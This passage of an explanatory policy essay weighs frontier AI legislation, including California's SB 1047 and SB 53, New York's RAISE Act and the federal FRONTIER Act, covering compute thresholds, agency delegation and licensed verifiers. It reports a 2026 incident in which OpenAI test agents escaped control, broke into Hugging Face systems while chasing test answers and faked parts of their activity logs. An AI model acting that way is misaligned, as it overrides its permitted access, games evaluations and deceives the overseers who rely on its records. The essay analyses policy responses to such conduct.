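The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticised the February draft in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*. Under that draft, developers could certify under penalty of perjury, before training a model, that it would not have hazardous capabilities. ITIF objected that nobody can reliably predict this, and quoted a leading paper in favour of frontier regulation as support. Developers who did not certify this had to go through nine steps, one of which was to "implement all covered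 guidance". This included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a new state office and other standards bodies, as well as industry best practices. Some of that guidance might have conflicted, and much of it would have been tentative, so the draft would indeed have required developers to follow guesses.

The May draft still required early certification, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *California’s Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (2024) made a similar complaint. The Foundation, another think tank, thought the law should require only operational and cybersecurity measures before training, and certification of a model's safety no earlier than deployment. It also feared that the shutdown duty would discourage companies from publishing their models, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Third, it objected to holding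 developers responsible for misuse. In 2000 a 15-year-old known as MafiaBoy used a personal computer to take down several large websites, causing damage estimated at between $7.5 million and $1.2 billion, but nobody thought Microsoft should pay for it.

The legislators addressed much of this by dropping the certification and the penalty of perjury, limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, and replacing the duty to implement guidance with a duty to consider it.

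Other critics objected to the bill's whole approach. Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur, said it made the mistake of "regulating AI technology instead of AI applications", according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher, said the bill seemed almost like science fiction and wanted a narrower one about near-term harms. Eight California members of Congress called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Newsom, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports.

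Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) combined several of these objections. Besides warning about false security and smaller models, he complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large one. He came closest to the practice claim when he wrote that strategies for preventing catastrophic harm were "rapidly evolving". He wanted any law to rest on "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe. His message thus supports a short delay to gather evidence, but gives little support for waiting until the science is settled.

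### The supporters' answers and what has happened since

Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that people were already trying to cause the harms in the bill, and that the question was whether large models should make it easier for them. This answers critics who called the harms science fiction, but it does not show that anyone knew how to prevent them. He made a more relevant point after the veto, in a statement quoted by Legal Dive, when he said that companies building a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". If the alternative to an imperfect requirement is no requirement, critics have to show that the imperfect one would do more harm than good.

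In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz argued against regulating uses instead, because if developers build an unsafe system, the state cannot enforce restrictions on what people do with it, let alone on what the system itself does. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument. It involved no customer and no application, only models that a company was testing, so a law about uses would barely have applied. The Foundation for American Innovation's position has held up better than Ng's, since OpenAI turned out to need cybersecurity before deployment.

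Newsom was partly right about smaller models. Better methods have let Anthropic build leading models with less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, so SB 1047 would not have covered them. But the agents that have broken into other organisations' systems belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all large companies of the kind the bill targeted.

The advice to wait for standards, the fourth step of the argument, has held up worst. ITIF and Newsom both pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance at the time. After President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of that work, the Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI. There are still no binding federal standards, so a legislator who accepted that advice in 2024 would still be waiting.

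It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered it. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request, but only if this demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. The shutdown requirement would probably not have helped much either, since OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

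The audits, which would have begun in 2026, are a better candidate, because an auditor might have noticed that the company could not reliably contain or monitor its agents. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let California start setting up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

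Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they do not regret opposing SB 1047 in 2024. Khanna prefers a federal institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the attack. He may be right about the cause, but a law aimed at one training method would depend far more than SB 1047 did on a current theory of what makes AI dangerous.

### Three ways to write a safety duty

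The main reply is that the argument's second step is true only of some laws. A legislature can require a developer to be careful, or to say how it is being careful, without choosing the precautions.

The most rigid design prescribes a specific test. For example, a statute might forbid releasing any model that scores above 50% on a named hacking test. Developers would know exactly what to do, and regulators could easily check compliance. But such a test can stop being informative within about 15 months, as CORE-Bench did, and developers would still have to run it until the legislature changed the rule.

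Under the second design, which SB 53 uses, the developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. When a test stops being informative, the developer can replace it without waiting for the legislature. It can also limit its obligations by replacing a demanding test with an easy one or by promising little in the first place.

The third design is a general duty of reasonable care, backed by liability. American courts sometimes explain this duty with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. A company is careless if it fails to take a precaution when

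B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that for $2 million a year a developer could monitor its test agents closely enough to prevent a break-in that would cost others $1 billion. If the yearly chance of such a break-in is 1%, the expected loss is $10 million and the developer must pay for the monitoring. If its models can barely hack and the chance is 0.01%, the expected loss is $100,000 and it need not. The same rule thus demands more as models become more capable, and no legislator has to amend it.

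Courts can even require precautions that an industry has not adopted. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. No statute required radios, and few owners supplied them.

But that ruling came four years after the storm. Under a duty of care, a developer may not know what the law requires until a judge reviews its conduct, and the judge will have to estimate a probability that the experts could not agree on. Liability can still deter carelessness, but it deters less when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. A company that would be bankrupt after a $50 billion disaster has no more to lose from one that costs $500 billion.

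| Design | How it ages | Certainty for developers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed test | Badly, once models outgrow the test or learn to cheat | High | Strong while the test works, weak afterwards |
| Developer's own framework | Well, if the developer revises it in good faith | Fairly high, because the developer wrote it | Limited to what the developer promises |
| Reasonable care with liability | Best, because the standard rises with the danger | Low until courts have decided some cases | Potentially strong, but mostly after harm |

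California's suit against OpenAI shows how general duties can remain useful long after they are written. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on a public nuisance provision from 1872. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored earlier signs of escape. A court has yet to decide whether the allegation is true or whether nuisance law applies.

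The suit also shows that general law lacks a reporting duty. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued in mid-November, which is quick for a lawsuit. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI had been required to report such events, the state could have learned of many of them before the attack.

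The designs work better together, because a court can measure a company's conduct against its published framework. The complaint against OpenAI, for example, accuses it of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. SB 1047 would have combined the developer's own protocol with a duty of reasonable care and outside audits. SB 53 kept the framework but left out the duty of care and the audits.

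### SB 53's first year

SB 53 leaves developers a great deal of freedom. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), a developer's framework must address subjects such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity, outside evaluators and incident response. The developer must review it every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. But as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote of an earlier version, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. The law also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about their risks and compliance, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

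This approach has avoided the problem the objection predicts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that several developers updated their frameworks in 2025 to add sections on harmful manipulation, on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and on models that copy themselves and adapt. These updates were voluntary. If a 2024 statute had listed the risks a framework must cover, legislators would probably have had to amend it to require any of these sections.

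The drawback is that the frameworks differ considerably in how they define levels of risk, how often they call for tests and how much margin they leave before a danger threshold. If a model proves too dangerous, some commit the developer to deleting it and others only to pausing development. In November 2026, more than ten months after California's law took effect, Singer and colleagues still listed how detailed the frameworks should be among the state's open questions.

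Developers can also weaken a framework without readers noticing. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For 64% of material changes (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would not learn what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the subject counts as disclosure. Of the traced changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less likely to disclose these clearly than changes that strengthened one.

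These figures cover revisions from before and after SB 53, so they do not measure the law's effect. An AI system also did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Not every weakening is a bad sign. A developer that drops a useless test has removed a commitment, but this kind of adaptation is what makes frameworks attractive. Outsiders, however, often cannot tell such a change from a retreat. SB 53 requires developers to justify a revision, but Zhu points out that it does not require them to list what changed. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with each recent revision of its main safety policy, so a duty to publish one would not be hard to meet. But Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate framework, apparently written with SB 53 in mind, so nobody outside the company can check the list of changes it gives for that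 framework.

The first public dispute over compliance came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. They disagreed over whether the company had followed its own framework. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), Calvin complained that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed them. Whoever was right, a law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones.

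The Hugging Face attack in the summer was a harder test of SB 53. The law has four categories of critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena explain that three require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. They thought the attack might meet the first two conditions and that the last would be the hardest to meet. On 10 August an official from the state's emergency office told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. At the same hearing Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

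The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let outside investigators, including METR, look into it, and they found that about 700 agents had taken part. But the investigators had to agree not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and they could look at only 18 days of activity, although the company had detected irregularities in May. When the state sued, the front page of its complaint cited two older laws and not SB 53. One of them, the unfair competition law, can also apply to conduct that breaks other statutes, so SB 53 may still play some part in the case.

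In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Outdated or weak from the start

A safety requirement is outdated only if it would have worked against the AI that existed when it passed and no longer does. A requirement that would have failed even then was weak from the start, so its failure is not evidence that laws cannot keep up with AI.

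Most of SB 53's failures were of the second kind, and critics identified several of them early. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned before the law took effect that it had no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". In January, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly called what the law provides "disclosure of intent".

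Legislators had stronger options. SB 1047 had required outside audits, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that earlier drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general update its definitions, a power the final version removed. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener may have had no political choice, but a lack of knowledge about AI does not explain why the audits were dropped.

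| Part of SB 53 | What went wrong | Outdated or weak from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Better methods let leading models fall below it | Largely outdated |
| No outside audit | Nobody independent routinely checks compliance | Weak from the start |
| Explanation of framework changes | Developers need not list each change | Weak from the start |
| Incident categories that require injury, death or huge damage | The state hears about a danger only after the harm | Weak from the start |
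| Incident category for deceptive models | The attack on Hugging Face did not clearly fit it | Some of each |

The last row is the closest SB 53 comes to the failure the objection predicts. Legislators seem to have imagined a model that turns against its developer and hides it, but the 2026 incident involved a swarm of agents trying to get the answers to a test. Mission Local reports that the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, so the legislators were not entirely wrong, but they had made reporting depend on one theory of how control is lost. The other condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, would have been a poor one in any year, because officials often need the report before they can judge the risk.

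Arnold and Llerena suggest basing reporting instead on how much an event would teach the government or the public about the risks. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas like biology and hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone had been hurt. AB 1 would widen the duty similarly. Such a rule would produce more reports, some of them trivial, and leave developers less certain what to report. But it would have covered the Hugging Face attack without anyone having to foresee why the agents escaped.

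## Laws written to be updated

A legislature that cannot foresee how a definition will become outdated can write a statute that sets the aims and grants the powers, and let an agency, or a private body that the agency licenses, revise the thresholds and tests. This is common in other fields. Congress, for example, left it to the Environmental Protection Agency to set safe levels for common air pollutants and told it to review them every five years, though the agency has often missed that deadline.

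Frontier laws and bills vary widely in how much they hand over:

| Mechanism | Who acts | How fast | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Head of a new federal AI office | At any time, after public notice and comment | New thresholds must still protect against major security risks |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | At any time, but a change waits three to six months for objections | Parliament or the member states can block a change or revoke the power |
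| SB 53 | Department of Technology advises, legislature decides | Advice every year from 1 January 2027 | Advice covers three definitions, and any change needs a new statute |
| SAFE AI draft | CAISI | Most powers start 18 months after passage | Court review, as for any federal agency |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), thresholds | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Review at least every two years; a change binds 180 days or more after publication | May raise thresholds but not lower them |
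| FRONTIER Act (July text), verification | Private verifiers with a federal licence | As verifiers revise their methods | A verifier with obsolete methods loses its licence |
| Expiry clause | Legislature | On a date fixed in the law | The law or power lapses if legislators do not vote |

### What the clauses allow

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote the broadest clause for updating thresholds. Its model bill set an initial threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which a critic said would cover too many models at first and later perhaps none. The drafters replied that the head of the bill's new office could change any technical threshold in the definitions as algorithms improved, including the thresholds for AI chips and computing clusters.

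Article 51 of the AI Act is almost as flexible. It requires the Commission to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. Its power to amend the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states object.

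Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the threshold. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), to address opponents' concerns, legislators replaced the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer with a yearly report from the Department of Technology. The department's usual work includes approving and overseeing the state's own IT projects.

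The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the report must consider: outside opinion, the thresholds in federal and international rules, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The criteria of advance notice and simplicity favour training compute over tests of capability. The department must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but has no such duty for the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed in the summer of 2026.

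The SAFE AI draft would delegate much more. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could limit the inputs to frontier development and the growth of capabilities, and require developers to maintain specified levels of human oversight. They conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers would let the agency respond to a new kind of risk without going back to Congress, whereas a power over thresholds only lets an agency change who has to comply.

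### Licensed verifiers

The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough. To apply for a licence, an organisation would have to submit a plan covering its tests and methods, and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days of passage, and the rules would have to provide for revoking a licence if technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

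King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this the bill's greatest strength. The parts that depend on model size or training cost will age, but Congress could replace them and leave the verification system in place. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes the idea, makes a similar case in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. He thinks writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

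The MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports that Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for these verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause forces legislators to vote again if they want to keep a law, which can prompt them to update it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad, was due to expire in April 2024. Courts had recently held that its definition of a communications provider did not cover a certain kind of company, and Congress widened the definition when it renewed the section. Without the deadline, Congress might have left the gap open for years.

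Congress can also miss the deadline, as it did when it let a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, during a government shutdown. It then passed only a short extension. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that a 2026 draft, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would have renewed that law through 2035.

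Expiry clauses work best when both parties value what will lapse. Most members of Congress, for example, wanted some version of section 702. Opponents could end a contested frontier law just by blocking its renewal, so its supporters have reason to prefer a compulsory review, or an expiry date on a single power, as in the AI Act.

### How long a rule takes

The first objection to delegation is that agencies are slow too. A federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, respond to the significant ones and then publish a final rule. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. In 2012 the GAO found that workplace safety standards issued since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average.

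OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that pace, a company would replace its leading model about nine times during a four-year rulemaking.

GAO's averages probably overstate how long it would take to change one number, since many of the rules it studied required long analyses of health effects and costs. But even a definition can take years. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Congress allowed three and a half years for the final rule, but Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, wrote in June 2026 that after four years there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

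One reply is that Congress can set deadlines, as the FRONTIER Act does, though agencies often miss them. A better reply is that some agencies have moved much faster. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips to China. One of its tests was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia built the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but were still very powerful. A year later the department dropped the test and relied mainly on a chip's total processing performance. The new rule took effect in November 2023, 13 months after the original.

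This closely resembles the problem with training compute, because a technical threshold had stopped covering the products it was aimed at. Commerce could move quickly because Congress exempts export controls from the usual notice-and-comment process. Congress could do the same for compute thresholds, but developers would then have less warning and less chance to point out mistakes. Khan also values public consultation as a safeguard against capture, in which the companies an agency regulates come to steer its decisions.

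### What courts now require

For forty years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Suppose a statute covered "the most capable models" and an agency took this to mean any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could argue that the model was far behind the leading ones and so was not covered, and the judge would not have to accept the agency's reading.

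The remedy is for Congress to state the agency's power explicitly in the statute. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may give an agency authority to define a term, and a court then checks that the agency has stayed within that authority and given good reasons. Judges also remain fairly deferential to agencies on technical facts, such as how quickly algorithms are improving. The ruling does not apply to California courts' review of state agencies or to the European Commission.

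An explicit power to update a law can still be too narrow. The July FRONTIER text requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms usually mean the compute threshold should be lower, but the text only allows the Under Secretary to raise it. An Under Secretary who lowered it anyway would very probably lose in court. King wants Congress to allow changes in both directions and, preferably, to also cover models that score high enough on benchmarks.

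The same text refers to the threshold in "subsection (l)" of its definitions, but the definitions are numbered, not lettered. L is the twelfth letter and the twelfth definition is of a frontier model, so a court would probably work out what Congress meant. But a developer's lawyers would much rather dispute a clause with a mistake like this than one without.

### Staff and access

An agency can use its powers well only if it understands the models. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Under a plan OpenAI published in June 2026, it would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that an understaffed CAISI would therefore give the public almost no protection while still delaying companies a little.

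Congress can provide both access and money. The SAFE AI draft would provide access through its in-house evaluators. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the FRONTIER Act's forerunner authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

Private verifiers could supply expertise that the government lacks, but few of them exist. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, therefore argues that the government should do the checking at first and hand it over gradually as a private market develops. Khan similarly suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry could. This seems right for the next few years, because the government would need only one good team rather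 than the several that a market would need.

### Too much discretion, or none in practice

Developers worry that an agency with broad powers will be unpredictable, and they already have some reason to. In an August proposal, ARI (2026) said the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". A statute could make the government more predictable by requiring it to publish its criteria and reasons. Under the FRONTIER text, for example, a new threshold would apply only to later obligations, and emergency orders would lapse after 45 or 90 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

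Taking discretion away from the government often leaves companies to decide. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Senate leaders to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. SB 53 could also be criticized for leaving standards to the companies.

Capture is harder to prevent. Khan warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards is constantly open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology, which is usually the developer. Public comment helps, but companies have the money to prepare longer comments than anyone else. Barring staff from going straight to jobs at developers would also help, but it would make recruitment harder.

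An agency might also not use its powers. If a statute requires an agency to issue a rule by a certain date ("shall"), a court can order it to act, but a court will seldom intervene if the statute only allows the agency to change a threshold ("may"). The FRONTIER text requires a review every two years and a published explanation, but the Under Secretary only has to consider whether an increase is justified.

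### Whether verifiers would compete on leniency

Under the July text, each of the largest developers would choose its own verifier. King expects competition to reward excellence, because no developer would want a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer might also avoid one with a reputation for being strict.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this is a serious problem. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that many of these auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were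 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and their factories cut pollution.

King replies that a lenient verifier could lose its licence. This threat would work well if failures were frequent and visible, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for years before anything went wrong. GAO's annual reports on the verifiers' independence would be useful but would not change who hires them. Congress could instead adopt the Gujarat design, in which the Under Secretary would assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. Safety practices are harder to measure twice than smokestacks, but a second verifier could at least rerun some of the tests.

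### The record so far

No one has yet used a built-in power to change the compute threshold in a frontier law.

| Power | What happened |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110: Commerce to update the reporting threshold regularly | Commerce proposed reporting rules in September 2024 that kept 10^26 FLOP; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before they were final |
| SB 1047: yearly regulations from 2027 to update which models it covered | Governor Newsom vetoed the bill |
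| AI Act: Commission may amend the threshold | Still 10^25 FLOP |
| SB 53: yearly recommendations | First report due 1 January 2027; AB 1 proposed a lower threshold before that date |

The executive order had the most flexible power of the four, since Commerce could have changed the threshold without asking Congress, but the order was also the easiest to abolish. The Commission's power is more secure, but the Commission hasn't used it, and it is unclear whether that is a failing. The Commission may have been right to wait, since Kaplan's disclosure suggests that 10^25 is still a fairly sensible threshold, and some researchers want a higher one.

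SB 1047 would have required yearly regulations, described in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, that were binding, but under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only make recommendations. The department closed its call for evidence on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and six months before Kaplan disclosed how little compute most Claude models had used. It may consider both events on its own initiative, but outsiders could not raise them in their comments.

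California's most ambitious review came about separately from SB 53. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later the state recommended mandatory standards, independent checks at every stage of development, emergency shutdowns and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. SB 53's review, which covers three definitions, would not have required any of this. But most of the recommendations still need legislation, which Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue quickly from January, as Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports.

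So far, legislators and governors have responded to new evidence faster than the mechanisms meant to update laws without them. The record is short, and SB 53's mechanism has not yet been tested. The chip rules show that an agency can respond faster when it has clear authority and strong political support.

### Changing a threshold by rule and by statute

Suppose a federal frontier law is in force, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and an explicit power for the agency to lower it. On 1 January 2027 the agency decides to cut the threshold to 10^25. It takes three months to write a proposal, allows 60 days for comments and needs four more months to finish the rule. The total of about nine months is close to the quickest case in GAO's study. The alternative is for California to make the same cut through AB 1, assuming the bill follows the usual legislative calendar.

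| Stage | Agency rule | California statute |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027: drafting begins | 7 December 2026: Bauer-Kahan introduces AB 1 |
| Proposal and debate | 1 April to 31 May 2027: public comment | Spring and summer 2027: committee hearings and votes |
| Decision | 1 October 2027: agency publishes the final rule | September and October 2027: legislature passes the bill, governor signs |
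| In effect, with a 30-day wait | 31 October 2027 | Not applicable |
| In effect, with the FRONTIER text's 180-day wait | 29 March 2028 | Not applicable |
| In effect, on the usual date | Not applicable | 1 January 2028 |

With a 30-day wait, the agency's rule would take effect two months before the California legislature's change, but with the 180-day wait in the FRONTIER text, it would take effect almost three months after. If the rule took four years, the average GAO found, it would take effect in about January 2031.

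The agency looks better when compared with Congress. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to formal bill in seven weeks, which one supporter called "astounding" for Congress, but neither chamber has passed it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A one-line amendment might pass faster if its sponsors attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December. It would then take effect around the end of 2027, but only if opponents lacked the votes to block it.

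An agency's advantage should grow with the second change, since it can start again without needing a new legislative majority. California would need another bill, which on the usual calendar could take effect in January 2029. But an Under Secretary who reviewed the threshold only every two years, as the FRONTIER text allows, would next decide in autumn 2029, and the change would not become binding until spring 2030.

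On either route, the threshold will be somewhat out of date by the time it applies, because of algorithmic progress at the yearly factor g used earlier. If g is 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP that takes effect in March 2028 will cover roughly the capabilities that 4 × 10^25 covers at the start of 2027. If g is 6, the equivalent is 9 × 10^25, and the agency will have gained almost nothing. To cover the capabilities it had in mind when it started, the agency would have to choose a threshold between about 1 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and defend it in the public comments against developers who could truthfully say that no model of that size was dangerous yet.

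## Whether an early law helps or blocks a better one

Legislators who cannot count on an agency to keep a law current may have to decide whether to pass a bill they expect to become outdated. Such a bill may do some good while it lasts, but its larger effect could be on the next law. Even people who agree about the dangers of AI are sharply divided over whether the bill would help or block a better one.

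### Two predictions

Supporters of early legislation argue that a modest law makes it easier to adopt stronger rules once an accident has made them politically possible. Even after the law's thresholds go out of date, the government still has staff who understand frontier models, developers have a channel for reporting to them, and legislators have a text to amend.

Critics expect a weak early law to block a stronger one. Legislatures give a subject like AI safety serious attention only occasionally, and they may use one of those opportunities to pass a weak law. Members can then tell voters they have dealt with the problem, and companies can argue that a new bill is premature until the old one has had time to work. A federal law can also block better state laws directly by overriding them.

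A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let w be the good that the weak law does by itself, and S the additional good that a strong law would do. Let p be the chance of getting the strong law if the weak one passes, and q the chance if it does not. The weak law is worth passing if

w + (p − q) × S > 0

The foothold argument implies that p is larger than q, and the crowding-out argument implies that it is smaller. If S is ten times w, passing the weak law is a mistake only if it cuts the chance of the strong one by more than ten percentage points. But w shrinks as a law ages, so whether to pass a bill that will soon be obsolete depends almost entirely on how it would affect later law.

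Nobody can measure p and q. But preemption is easier to judge than political attention, because legislators have to specify in a bill which state laws it would override.

### The exchange over the RAISE Act

By June 2025 New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it. That version would have required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of a disaster that killed over 100 people or did over $1 billion of damage. The attorney general could have sued violators for $10 million to $30 million.

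Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who accepts the need for targeted rules on catastrophic risk, opposed the bill in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He thought the penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. He also expected the attorney general to have too few resources and to use them badly. He found terms like "appropriate" ambiguous and doubted that there were enough independent auditors.

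Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, and Dean Ball had raised mostly similar objections to California's SB 1047 a year earlier. In a Lawfare article, they called on Congress to override all state AI regulation, partly because one state's view of the right trade-off on risk "may not be representative of the country as a whole".

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025), who teaches law at the University of Houston, replied to all three that their criticisms, while not exactly wrong, would count against almost any law. Every statute has some vague terms, and every regulator has a limited budget. He thought critics who want a better federal bill therefore have to describe it and give some reason to expect Congress will pass it. He saw no such bill coming from a Congress and president hostile to AI safety regulation, so he expected defeating RAISE to produce a worse law or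 none.

Salib also thought it was too early to worry about a patchwork of state laws. No state then had a law on catastrophic AI risk, so the first one would have no others to conflict with. Other states might copy it, and if they passed incompatible laws, Congress could later override them.

Eighteen months later, Congress has passed no frontier AI law, and the states have copied one another. *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, describes the transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. The piece was also published in Lawfare.

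However, the copying seems to have weakened the bill that Salib was defending. Before Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, she got legislators to agree to amendments that brought it close to California's more modest SB 53 and removed the duty to guard against unreasonable risks. Illinois then went further than either state by requiring outside audits.

The Illinois audits also give some support to Frazier's doubts about state capacity. Bullock notes that the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices but gives no agency explicit power to define them. Developers will choose and pay their auditors, so he expects the auditors to compete on leniency. He thinks that the provisions are well designed but that Illinois cannot run a complex audit programme for companies in other states.

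### Options that governments may lose

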